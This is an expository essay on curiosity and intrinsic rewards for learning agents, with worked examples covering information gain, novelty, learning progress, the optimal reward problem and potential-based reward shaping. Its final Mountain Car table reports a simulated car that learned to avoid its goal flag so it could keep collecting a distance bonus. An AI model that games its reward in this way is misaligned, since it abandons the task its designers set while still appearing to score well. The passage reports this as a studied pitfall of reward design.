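The reward per bit favours the first test over the useless second one because an agent that is already 84% sure has less left to learn. A flat bonus for every test would not have worked. Without a bonus, each test is worth −0.02 to the short-sighted agent, so any bonus large enough to make it run the first would also make it run the second.

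Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, proved a more general result about how strong curiosity must be. Their agent scores each action by multiplying its expected information gain by a curiosity weight and subtracting its expected regret, then chooses the action with the highest score. Regret is how far the outcome falls short of what the agent wants. The weight must be at least the lowest ratio of expected regret to information gain among the available actions. If the price of a test counts as regret, the minimum weight is 0.02/0.100 = 0.20, the lower end of the range in the example.

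When the weight meets this condition, and the possible explanations of the data can be told apart, the agent's beliefs approach the truth. Under related conditions, its total regret is also limited. But the number of steps in Li and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to the largest curiosity weight the agent uses, and they warn that an overly curious agent may neglect its goals.

### Is understanding useful on average?

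The reward per bit worked well in the example because the tests were about what the agent had to guess. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin that nobody has bet on and offers to show the agent the result. Seeing it would give the agent one bit, ten times as much as the first test. With w at 0.25, the agent would give up as much as 0.25 for a fact it can't use. *Causality in the human niche* notes that novelty brings uncertainty, which isn't necessarily useful.

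The reward can also lead an agent to investigate a relevant question when little depends on the answer. Suppose a correct guess earns 0.1 instead of 1. The best two-step plan now adds only 0.0084 to the agent's payoff, while the tests still subtract 0.0284 on average. An agent without a drive would rightly skip them. With w at 0.25, the agent would run them anyway and lose 0.02 on average. A drive that weakened for unimportant questions, as Chater and Loewenstein think the human drive does, would reduce such losses, but the agent would then need a rough idea of which questions were important.

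Whether understanding is useful on average depends on the world the agent lives in. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, a study of where fruit flies lay their eggs, Mery and Kawecki (2004) describe the usual view in biology that learning should benefit animals whose environment varies, while a constant environment should favour fixed, inherited responses. If the same food is always best, an insect that hatches preferring it gains nothing by learning about the alternatives. Learning would also be no help in a world that changed so fast that patterns disappeared as soon as anyone noticed them, because a good explanation of past events would not apply to later ones.

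The environment also affects what an agent should be curious about. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey, 2017) proposes that people are curious about whatever most increases the usefulness of what they know. That means completely new things in some environments and things of intermediate complexity in others. A drive that suits one environment may therefore make an agent curious about the wrong things in another.

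Wojtowicz and colleagues support the premise that understanding is useful on average mainly by comparison with basic research, education and artificial learners. They don't measure how often it turns out to be useful. Famous discoveries aren't enough to establish the premise, because the average has to include all the time people spent understanding things that never helped them.

### What sets the strength of the drive?

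Something other than case-by-case calculation has to set w, because an agent that calculated the right value for each decision would need to know what the information was worth, and so would face the forecasting problem again.

Evolution could adjust the strength of a drive to understand gradually, without any forecasts. Creatures vary in how much they enjoy understanding things, and those whose enjoyment happens to suit their environment leave more descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that natural selection can easily make such small adjustments. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) cites computer models in which selection for reproductive success in changing environments could produce intrinsic rewards.

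But evolution can only adjust a drive to past conditions, not tailor it to every situation. If each test in the example cost 0.05 instead of 0.02, the best plan would stay the same and still be worthwhile, but w would have to lie between about 0.50 and 0.79. No single value of w suits both prices. An agent with w at 0.25 would never start testing at the higher price, and one with w at 0.6 would waste money at the lower price.

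The designer of an artificial agent can vary the weight given to information. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes a schedule that estimates how large this weight must be for information to compete with the agent's immediate goals, and reduces it as the agent becomes sure enough of what it needs to know. Curiosity is high only when the agent lacks information that matters to its decision. This works best when the designer can say in advance what the agent is trying to find out. When knowledge has no known use, the schedule has no decision on which to base the weight.

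Experience may also change the strength of a drive. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, proposes that an agent scores each possible question on four separately weighted factors: how much uncertainty the answer would remove immediately, how much effort the question would take to pursue, what it may lead to later, and the value of leaving it open for now. Someone used to quick, easy answers may come to give more weight to settling questions immediately and less to where they lead.

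Monosov offers this as a conceptual framework. It doesn't imply that easy answers always make people less curious, since they may also free up time for harder questions. But it shows how a reward for immediate understanding can favour unproductive questions. Answering a trivia question may remove a lot of uncertainty without leading to other discoveries, while a difficult scientific question may satisfy less at first but open up a new field. The drive is supposed to stand in for benefits that the agent can't foresee, and it does this badly if the most immediately satisfying questions are the least productive.

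### Does it have to be a drive?

If the premises hold, an agent needs some easily computed substitute for forecasting the value of knowledge, but the premises don't show that this substitute must be a feeling. In the example, w is just a number in a formula, and the agent makes the same choices whether or not it enjoys anything.

In 1967 Herbert Simon described the more general problem of directing limited mental resources without using them up in the process. *The Economics of Attention* names two kinds of solution that people rely on: feelings, such as curiosity and boredom, and automatic reactions, such as turning towards a loud noise or noticing a face in a crowd. The automatic reactions also help people learn about their surroundings without calculating the benefit, but they need no pleasure or discomfort.

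People might also get round the forecasting problem without a drive to understand. They could follow a rule of reading outside their own field for an hour each evening, or take the advice of a teacher who knows what tends to be useful. They could also study widely to serve their ordinary goals, if they had learned from experience that this helps.

A drive to understand has some advantages over a fixed rule. The evening reader will spend the full hour on a dull book unless the rule includes a condition for stopping. A reward for understanding fades when the book stops teaching them anything, and they can weigh it against being tired or having a train to catch. But a more detailed rule could also account for these things, especially if the agent had learned it over many similar choices. The forecasting argument is a reason to expect any agent with limited foresight to use some shortcut, and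 a drive to understand is one of several that would fit.

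## What exactly should the drive reward?

A drive for sense-making needs a measure of understanding, and an agent with the wrong measure may spend its time watching a random flicker or sitting in an empty room. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein favour code length, the length of the shortest description the agent can find for some data. They calculate in *The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making* that reading "GNIKAMESNES" as "sensemaking" backwards shortens its description by nine units.

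That count treats a letter, a word and an instruction as equally long, so measuring in bits is more realistic. Each letter is one of 26, so spelling out eleven takes 11 × log₂ 26 = 51.7 bits. Suppose the reader knows 65,536 words and sixteen simple tricks, such as reversing a word or dropping its vowels. Picking a word then takes 16 bits and picking a trick takes 4. The new description is 20 bits long, so the insight saves about 32.

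By the same reckoning, "TAC" isn't worth reading as "cat" backwards. Spelling out the three letters takes 14 bits, while specifying the word and the reversal takes 20. Code length therefore gives some protection against seeing patterns in very little data, because an explanation has to save more bits than it takes to state.

### The level of sense and changes in it

Chater and Loewenstein put this trade-off into a formula. Let K be whatever a person is trying to explain at the moment, B their background knowledge and e a possible explanation. The total code length is:

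C(e, K | B) = C(e | B) + C(K | e, B)

The first term on the right is the length of the explanation, and the second is the length of everything the person must add to recover K exactly. "Trains are unreliable" is a short explanation of a month of delays, but the person must still list every delay separately. A diary of the delays leaves nothing to add, but it is as long as the data. "The 8.10 is late whenever it rains" may keep both terms small. In the model, a person chooses the explanation with the smallest total, and the sense they make of K rises as that total falls.

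A new fact changes the total by joining the person's background knowledge. Chater and Loewenstein cite a theorem from coding theory that an observation can't, on average, make the best description longer. This is the code-length counterpart of Good's result about free evidence. A particular fact can still make the description longer. In their example, partly covered shapes are easy to describe as six capital letters until the viewer learns that they come from an ancient Egyptian tablet. The Egyptians had no Latin alphabet, so the viewer has to give up that simple explanation.

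The model treats the level of sense and changes in that level as separate sources of satisfaction. People can enjoy having a coherent story about their lives, and also enjoy the moment when a new fact improves it. Both belong alongside V, a person's evaluation of how well their life is going. If S is the level of sense, the person's total utility after learning a fact a is:

U(a) = α × U_A(V, S) + β × μ₁(ΔV) + γ × μ₂(ΔS)

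U_A is the part that depends on levels, and it rises with both V and S. ΔV and ΔS are the changes the fact causes. The functions μ₁ and μ₂ give losses more weight than gains, which is one reason people may avoid facts that threaten a good explanation. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each part.

V and S often move in opposite directions. News of a child's arrest for possessing drugs may explain the child's erratic moods, so S rises while V falls. If someone dedicates a book to a person they seemed to dislike, V rises for that person but S falls, because the dedication contradicts a tidy view of the relationship. Chater and Loewenstein suggest that this opposition between V and S may explain the relief people sometimes feel when bad news finally arrives.

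Because the person may not be able to find the shortest description, S depends on the best explanation they have found so far. It also depends on the language the brain uses for its descriptions, and what that language is is still an open question. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention candidates that range from a full programming language to simple grammars that can express far fewer patterns.

### The dark-room problem

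An agent that wanted only a high level of sense in its experience could get it by looking at a blank wall all day, because that experience has a very short description. Predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in predicting its own experience, faces the same difficulty. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone ask why a creature with that aim would ever leave a dark, silent room.

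Hunger doesn't solve the problem, because hunger in a dark room gets steadily worse and is therefore easy to predict. The neuroscientist Karl Friston replied that people don't expect to live in dark rooms, so they would find it surprising to be in one. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain that "surprise" here depends on the agent's existing model of the world. Natural selection may have built an aversion to starvation and thirst into that model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might well expect to be in the dark.

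Sun and Firestone think this reply is either false or empty. It may be false because people may have no predictions about how long they linger in rooms. It is empty if a theorist can explain any behaviour by adding a prediction that the agent will behave that way, since such an explanation rules nothing out. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding, which Noam Chomsky dismissed for the same reason. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone also imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily need. An agent that expected only to be fed and warm should be content there, but most people would still leave.

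A more promising reply comes from active inference, the version of predictive processing in which agents also act to make their predictions come true. In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues point out that an agent that wants to predict well over a long period has a reason to seek new information, even if it makes more mistakes at first. Such an agent minimises expected free energy, which has two parts. One concerns reaching the states the agent prefers, and the other rewards expected information gain. They stress that the second part follows from the mathematics of planning ahead and is not an extra assumption.

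Schwartenbeck and colleagues had earlier proposed valuing a policy by its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes, a measure of how widely they vary. When several outcomes are about equally good, the agent tries them all. The researchers suggest this is why people enjoy variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. But entropy also rises when the variety comes from tossing a coin, whereas the agent stops gaining information about how the coin works once it knows the coin is fair. Seth and colleagues' version is therefore closer to a reward for understanding.

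Sun and Firestone object that the longer view is too vague, because it could mean a day or a lifetime. They also doubt that it explains why people replay a favourite song, or why a terminally ill patient finally takes an exciting trip. These are good objections to the claim that prediction is the source of everything people want, but much weaker objections to using information gain as the measure for one motive among several. The drive for sense-making requires only the latter.

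### Five rival measures

Engineers have tried many rewards that might get an agent out of the room. Suppose an agent is watching three lights, each of which shows red or green once a second. The first is random. The second alternates, but the agent hasn't noticed and gives each colour a 50% chance. The third changes colour when the agent presses a switch, and the agent already knows how the switch works.

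A novelty count rewards the agent more for things it has rarely seen. A common version is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier sightings, so the first sighting earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The random light and the alternating light both show red and green equally often, so the agent earns the same reward from each, although only the alternating light has a pattern to discover.

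A reward for prediction error favors observations the agent didn't expect. If the agent gave an observation a probability of q, it receives −log₂ q bits of reward. It therefore receives 1 bit for every flash of the random light, however long it watches. The "noisy television" experiments with artificial learners made this weakness famous.

Information gain depends on which uncertainty is measured. If an agent measures its uncertainty about outcomes, it gains one bit from seeing the result of a fair coin toss. If it measures only its uncertainty about the rule that produces the outcomes, it gains nothing from a coin it already knows is fair. Rewards for exploration normally use uncertainty about the rule.

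Learning progress rewards better predictions. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, gives a typical formula:

reward = error of the old model on recent data − error of the new model on the same data

For ten flashes of the alternating light, the agent's old model has an error of 10 bits. Suppose the agent then learns the pattern, and its new model gives the correct colour a probability of 0.9 each time. The error on the same ten flashes falls to 10 × −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 1.5 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 8.5 bits. The comparison must use the same data for both models, or the agent could seem to make progress just by turning from the random light to a blank wall.

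Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes later. More exactly, it is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a later observation could carry about the agent's choice of actions.

| Measure | Random light | Alternating light | Light with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty count | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks slowly | Shrinks slowly |
| Prediction error | 1 bit per flash, forever | 1 bit per flash, until the agent sees the pattern | None |
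| Information gain about the rule | Some, until the agent knows the rule | Some, until the agent knows the rule | None |
| Learning progress | None on average | 8.5 bits for ten flashes, then very little | None |
| Empowerment | None | None | 1 bit per flash, forever |

Learning progress is the closest of these to a change in code length. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) defines how interesting something is as the rate at which an observer gets better at compressing it. Random noise and familiar patterns are both uninteresting, because an observer can't compress noise at all or compress a familiar pattern any further. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) says a curious agent should look for regularities it doesn't yet know but can learn quickly, and reserves the word "discovery"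 for unusually large gains.

Psychologists who model infant learning also use the idea. *Curiosity‐based learning in infants* cites a proposal by Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner that curiosity could come from a drive to maximise learning progress. On this view, what an agent is curious about changes with its abilities. Csaky remarks that a person a thousand years ago could hardly have been curious about differential topology, a branch of modern geometry.

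An agent rewarded for information gain benefits from finding out that the random light has no pattern, but an agent rewarded for learning progress doesn't, because it can't improve on its even guess. Knowing that lottery numbers have no pattern is useful, though, so measuring learning progress by code length can miss a kind of understanding that information gain includes.

### The alarm and the display

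In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) check intrinsic rewards against an independent standard. They assume the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward, so any failure comes from the reward itself and not from a poor learning algorithm.

Their standard compares policies by the evidence each one collects. Policy X is at least as good as policy Y if a forger could use a record of what an agent saw and did under X to fake a record of what would have happened under Y. The forger may use random numbers but doesn't know which of the possible worlds the agent is in. Given a long enough record from X, the forgeries must be able to match any stretch of Y's records as closely as anyone likes, in every possible world. X is strictly better if Y's records can't also be used to forge X's to this standard. The idea extends Blackwell's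 comparison of experiments, in which a clear radio signal can be used to imitate a crackling one.

Viteri and colleagues apply the standard to a machine whose alarm either stays silent forever or rings once, at a time the agent can't predict. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. "Inspect" reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes dark. "Play" doesn't reveal this, but it keeps the display running. The display shows digits, which the agent can control, and colours, which are random. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, and it can hear the alarm in either mode.

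Inspecting is strictly better than playing, because an agent that inspects can copy its record of the alarm and use the known rule to generate what the display would have shown. An agent that plays can't generate the answer that inspecting would have given, because however long the alarm has been silent, it may still ring later or may never ring. The agent has to guess, and in at least one possible world it will be wrong at least half the time.

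Novelty counts nevertheless lead the agent to play. After an inspection it sees mostly zeros, while the running display keeps showing it a mixture of symbols. Over 10,000 steps, the agent can earn a reward of at least 278 by playing, but at most 202 by inspecting. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips the inspection whenever the agent adds up its reward over 64 steps or more.

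Rewarding prediction error has the same result. The first observation carries two bits of surprise in either mode, because a random symbol is as hard to predict as the answer about the alarm. After that, each random colour on the running display adds another bit. The alarm is also at least as surprising, on average, to an agent that hasn't inspected as to one that has, so the agent gets more reward by staying ignorant.

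Empowerment favours play because the agent can choose the digit on a running display, which is worth one bit each time. The agent cannot influence a dark display, or the alarm in either mode. Rewards for varied behaviour failed in other small examples. For instance, an agent that tried to spread its time evenly over different states moved to a random state instead of running a test that would have revealed how its world worked.

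### Where information gain succeeds and fails

An agent rewarded for information gain inspects the alarm if the agent has a fixed number of steps or values later rewards less than earlier ones. The reward fails to favor inspection only when the agent adds up its gains over unlimited time and weights them equally. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to its ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 to the second, and so on, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. An agent that only listens removes both bits in the long run, on average, because every silent moment makes a later ring less likely. Inspecting and listening therefore both earn two bits in total, and the agent has no reason to prefer inspection.

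This failure requires infinitely many possible worlds. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the number is finite, and the agent gives each world some probability from the start, a strictly better policy always earns more total information gain. A finite list has a least likely world. If its probability is 1/100, an average error of 0.001 means the error in any single world is at most 0.1. An infinite list has no least likely world, so the average error can keep shrinking while the error stays large in less and less likely worlds.

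How an agent adds up its gains also matters. Suppose a machine contains four random bits. One button reveals all four at once, and the other reveals only three, one at a time. The information gain is 4 bits for the first button and 3 for the second. But if the agent is rewarded for how far its probabilities move at each step, it earns 1.875 from the first button and 3 from the second. It will therefore choose the second button and learn less, because several small updates can earn more than one large one. Information gain avoids this problem because its total depends only on how uncertain the agent is at the beginning and at the end.

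Viteri and colleagues also found a problem with rewards for compression. In their example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown fact about the world as a 0 or a 1, and the other shows the result of a coin toss. Whichever button the agent presses first, the machine repeats the result forever. Both buttons produce equally regular records, so a compressor that has no information about which button is which scores them the same. For at least one arrangement of the buttons, a policy that never learns the fact is among the best by this measure. The result is narrow, since other policies may score equally well, and a compressor given a description of the possible worlds might score the buttons differently.

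### A test in 22 sets of worlds

Viteri and colleagues designed a score that directly rewards an agent for collecting evidence from which a forger could imitate other policies. A strictly better policy always gets a higher score, even with infinitely many possible worlds. But no program can calculate such a score for every policy, so they tested simplified versions on 22 sets of four or eight small worlds. Each world allowed two actions and two possible observations at every step. They calculated the best policies directly instead of training agents.

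Each policy collected three observations, which were then used to imitate the hardest of 32,768 four-step policies. A version of the score that minimised the average error beat the Brier score, a close relative of information gain, in 18 sets and lost in 2. Another version, which minimised the largest error while earning at least as much Brier reward, beat the average-error version in 15 sets and lost in 6.

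In another comparison, Viteri and colleagues picked six three-step policies for each set, one from each method. They then gave each method four or five steps and counted the sets in which its new policy could imitate all six with an error of no more than 0.02:

| What the policy maximises or minimises | Successes with four steps | Successes with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
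| Brier score | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Novelty count | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |
| Average imitation error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Largest imitation error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |

With five steps, the novelty count was barely better than acting at random, and information gain was clearly better than both. The new scores came first with five steps but not with four. This is modest evidence for the new scores, because Viteri and colleagues designed the comparisons after looking at the cases. In an earlier test on ten sets, a similar score tied with the Brier score on five and lost to it on the other five.

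### Information about what?

Information gain and learning progress track understanding better than the other measures, because their rewards run out when the agent has nothing left to learn. Information gain requires a list of possible worlds with a probability for each, which someone reading a history of Venice doesn't have. Learning progress is easier to use in such cases, because it requires only the reader's old and new predictions.

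Neither one measures relevance. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two hidden bits, where an agent can read only one. Reading either gives the agent exactly one bit of information. A record of either bit can't imitate a record of the other, so their standard doesn't rank one above the other. If the first bit shows whether the milk is safe to drink and the second shows whether a stranger's cat is asleep, most people would want the first. But that preference comes from what they care about, and a more accurate measure of information would still give both bits the same value.

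Such cases are common. Viteri and colleagues directly compared 88 pairs of policies from the 22 sets, and in 84 of them each policy collected evidence that the other lacked. Their score handles these cases by giving a weight to each policy the agent might need to imitate. The proofs hold for any positive weights, so the agent has to get its priorities from somewhere else.

Compression has the same limitation. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short starting value, or seed, into a long series of digits that look random. An agent with limited computing power can't find the pattern, but if it learns the seed, it can replace millions of digits with a short description. Measured by code length, learning the seed would be an enormous insight, but it would be worthless to anyone who had no use for the digits.

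Chater and Loewenstein deal with relevance by assuming that people enjoy making sense of something only as far as it helps them make sense of their own lives. A great novel can help by changing how a reader sees other people. In the model, the reward depends largely on what K, the part of life that the person is trying to explain, includes. If it includes a friendship, the person will gain more from understanding the friend's behaviour than from learning the seed.

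## Can a limited agent do better with a reward that is not its goal?

A chess program rewarded only for winning gets one signal per game, which gives it little to learn from. Its designer may do better by also rewarding it for capturing the opposing queen, even though the designer cares only about wins. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, uses this example to separate the measure by which a designer judges an agent from the reward the agent pursues, which reinforcement learning usually treats as the same thing. The case for a drive to understand depends on the same distinction. Natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring, so it would favor a taste for understanding only if that taste led to more offspring than a taste for more obviously useful things would.

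### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a search problem. Let F be the measure of success, such as the number of meals an agent eats in its lifetime. An agent that pursues some reward r will learn and act in a certain way, which produces a life history h. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the highest average success:

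r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)], where h is the life of an agent that pursues r

"Argmax" picks the r with the highest average across all the environments the agent might be in. The searcher can be a human designer or natural selection.

If F itself is among the candidates, the winning reward by definition can't do worse than F, so the question is how often another reward does better, and by how much. An agent without limits should never do better with another reward, since it would do best by pursuing F directly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, therefore expect other rewards to help less as agents become more capable. A limited agent can do better with a reward other than F because its reward also affects what it learns along the way.

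Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated animal in a small grid of rooms with two boxes. To get food, the animal had to open a closed box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout the animal's life, but their positions varied from one life to the next. In one version, the animal lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes held no food for the first 10,000.

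The researchers tried 54,000 rewards, and the best one rewarded more than eating. Under it, a hungry animal received −0.05 at most steps but only −0.01 when a box was half open, so it preferred opening boxes to doing nothing. It spent the first half of its life playing with empty boxes, and by the time food appeared it already knew the way to them. It ate more over its lifetime than an animal with the best reward based only on eating. Some other rewards made the animal keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those animals ate less because they didn't stop to eat.

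This is a good model of how play could evolve without any animal knowing what play is for. But the search succeeded because every environment contained boxes that would eventually hold food. It produced a drive to open boxes, which is much narrower than a drive to understand.

### A bird with little foresight

Sorg and colleagues studied how an added reward can make up for particular limits on an agent. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and a worm lies at one of the three dead ends. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two. The bird can see the worm, but it may have to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach it. A bird that can plan only three steps ahead sees no difference between its options when the worm is more than three steps away, so it moves at random.

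The researchers added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. An action repeated on the next step earns nothing, one last taken two steps ago earns 0.5, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9. This makes the bird search systematically until it is close enough to reach the worm by planning.

They tested planning depths from zero to nine steps, found the best mix of the two rewards for each, and averaged the results over 200 runs of 200,000 steps. The added reward made no difference at depth zero, where the bird didn't plan and so couldn't use any reward, or at eight steps or more, where it could already plan its way to every worm. At the depths in between, the added reward helped a great deal. At some of them, a bird with the added reward did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps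 further ahead.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as necessary, but it could see the worm only when standing on it, and it had no memory of where it had already looked. Singh and colleagues report how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

| What the bird received a reward for | Average number of worms |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it had not taken lately | 408.7 |

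The bird that was rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world treated what it could see at the moment as the whole situation, so after finding a worm in one place it kept expecting worms there and got stuck. The best reward gave nearly seven times as much weight to neglected actions as to eating.

The added reward didn't fully make up for the bird's forgetfulness. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues found that the forgetful bird with the best reward ate 0.0745 worms per step, while a bird that kept track of where it had looked ate 0.1153. The forgetful bird's model of its world was still as bad at predicting worms as before, and the reward helped only by keeping the bird moving.

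### When knowledge is part of the situation

The bird experiments show that an added reward can help. Lidayan and colleagues offer a general account of why, based on the Bayes-adaptive decision problem, which goes back to work by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba in 1959. In an ordinary decision problem, an agent's situation consists of where it is and what surrounds it. The Bayes-adaptive version adds everything the agent has observed so far. In that version, two caterpillars on the same leaf are in different situations if only one has tasted a neighboring bush.

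In this larger problem, learning is a move from one situation to another, so a method of learning is a policy. The best policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile.

Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives it 21 units of food per step. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best plant in the area, but there is a 10% chance that a nearby bush gives 150 per step. Otherwise the bush gives nothing. Moving between the plants takes one step and uses 5 units. Each step's food counts 95% as much as the previous step's, so a constant supply of 21 is worth 21/0.05 = 420 in total.

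If the caterpillar tries the bush and finds it rich, it can stay there for a total of 150/0.05 = 3,000. If the bush is barren, the caterpillar gets nothing from its first bite, pays 5 to go back and then eats the weed, which comes to −5 × 0.95 + 420 × 0.95² ≈ 374. Before it tastes the bush, being there is therefore worth:

0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 ≈ 637

Exploring is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, including the journey's reward of −5 and the discount for one step's delay. The caterpillar should explore, even though it will probably find nothing.

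Many common learning algorithms would keep the caterpillar on the weed, because they choose actions as if its current beliefs were final. A caterpillar using such an algorithm compares only fixed plans. Eating the weed forever is worth 420, and moving to the bush and staying there regardless is worth 280. It never considers moving to the bush and staying only if the food is good, because that plan depends on something it has yet to learn.

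Even on the bush, the caterpillar would value a first bite there at only 0.1 × 150 + 0.95 × 394 ≈ 389, where 394 is the value of going back to the weed. Lidayan and colleagues print 369 for this estimate, but their formula gives 389. The true value is 637. The caterpillar's estimate is too low only because it doesn't foresee that it would change its plan if the bush turned out to be rich.

### Regret and misjudged value

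An agent's regret is the amount by which its results fall short of those of the best possible learner. Lidayan and colleagues show that it is the sum of what the agent loses at each step by choosing a worse action than the best one available:

regret = E[Σₜ γᵗ × (value of the best action at step t − value of the chosen action)]

The discount factor, γ, is 0.95 in the example. Each time the caterpillar eats the weed instead of leaving, it gets 21 units but delays an opportunity worth 600 by one step. That is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591, which is 9 less than leaving immediately. Because the caterpillar repeats the mistake at every step, its total discounted loss is 9/(1 − 0.95) = 180, the difference between the 600 it could get by leaving and the 420 it gets by staying.

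This formula uses the true values, so a misjudgement causes regret only if it changes a choice. An added reward has to correct only those misjudgements.

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's location would be worth if the agent knew only what it knew at the start. The value of information is how much the agent's experience since then changes that worth. For a caterpillar that has reached the bush but not tasted it, the value of opportunity is 637. If it then learns, without taking a bite, that the bush is rich, its situation is worth 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it learns that the bush is barren, its situation is worth 394, so the value of information is -243. The average value of information is about 18, which is positive because the caterpillar avoids a useless bite whenever the bush is barren.

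This division helps sort the rewards engineers have invented. Rewards for novelty, prediction error and information gain correct agents that neglect the value of information. A reward for getting closer to a visible goal corrects an agent that doesn't yet know how good the goal is. A penalty for surprise corrects an agent that underestimates danger, such as a driverless taxi that hasn't learned to keep away from erratic drivers. But the same penalty would also make the taxi avoid Times Square, because it can't predict the advertisements there.

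### The wrong bush

Whether a correction helps depends on how well it matches the misjudgement. Suppose the caterpillar with fixed beliefs can also plan a single trip: go to the bush, take one bite and return. It values this at −5 + 0.95 × 389 ≈ 365, which is 55 less than staying on the weed. A reward of 80 the first time it tastes a new plant is enough to make it go, and once it has tasted the bush it knows what to do. Its expected food rises from 420 to 600.

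The same reward would do harm if the bush were less promising. A reward of 200 per bit of information does somewhat better, because it shrinks when the bush is less promising. One bite provides 0.47 bits when the chance of a rich bush is 10%, which earns a reward of 94, but only 0.08 bits when the chance is 1%, which earns 16.

| What the bush may offer | Value of staying | Value of exploring | With 80 for a new taste | With 200 per bit |
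|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 150 per step | 420 | 600 | Explores | Explores |
| 1% chance of 150 per step | 420 | 376 | Explores | Stays |
| 10% chance of 30 per step | 420 | 372 | Explores | Explores |

The reward for information keeps the caterpillar from visiting a bush that is almost certainly barren. It doesn't help in the last case, where the caterpillar is just as uncertain as in the first but has much less to gain.

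Sorg's thesis also contains a general result in favour of rewarding uncertainty. Sorg considered an agent that revises its beliefs correctly but, like the caterpillar, can't take its future learning into account when it plans. Such an agent provably explores efficiently if it receives a reward in proportion to the variance of its beliefs about what its actions will do. Of the thesis's results on designed rewards, this one comes closest to supporting a drive to understand, because the reward draws the agent to whatever it knows least about and fades as it learns.

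### Rewards that the agent pays back

An added reward can also distract an agent permanently. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of reward that avoids this. The designer gives each situation a score φ, called its potential, and the agent receives:

added reward = γ × φ(new situation) − φ(old situation)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential rises from 0 to 10 when the agent makes a discovery. The agent immediately receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. At every later step, the potential stays at 10 and the agent receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. After discounting, these later rewards add up to −9, so the agent is rewarded for the discovery right away but gradually loses the whole reward.

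Over an unlimited future, the early bonus and later deductions change every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. But a learner that hasn't yet discovered the deductions will be attracted by the bonus, which can speed up its exploration.

Lidayan and colleagues extend the idea to potentials that depend on everything an agent has experienced, including what it has learned. They prove that only this form of added reward is certain never to change which way of learning is best. The result applies to meta-learning, in which training across many tasks shapes how an agent learns. For an ordinary agent learning a single task, they also require that the potential never fall and that it have an upper limit. Such a potential eventually stops rising noticeably, and from then on the added reward can't make a noticeably worse policy look best. If attempts at the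 task vary in length, the program must also apply any added reward still outstanding when an attempt ends early.

They first tested this on a choice between two slot machines, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. An agent had ten pulls to win as much as it could, and a training program improved its way of learning over many games. Early in training, the agents switched machines too much, so the researchers encouraged them to explore less by basing the potential on how often an agent had pulled the first machine to pay out. Training then produced good agents sooner and still ended with the best strategy. When the researchers used the same count as a plain reward, training ended with agents that stuck to the first machine to pay out, even if it was the bad one.

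Another test used the Mountain Car problem, in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag. It must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The car loses a point at every step, and each attempt ends after 200 steps or when it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared three added rewards, with ten training runs for each:

| Added reward | Effect on the car |
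|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley | Climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the flag and collect more of the reward |
| Potential based on current distance | Kept the right goal, but learned no faster |
| Potential based on the greatest distance so far | Explored further and reached the flag sooner |

The second reward probably failed because the car lost it again every time it rolled downhill. The third rewarded the car for discovering how to get higher, and the car couldn't lose that reward by rolling back.

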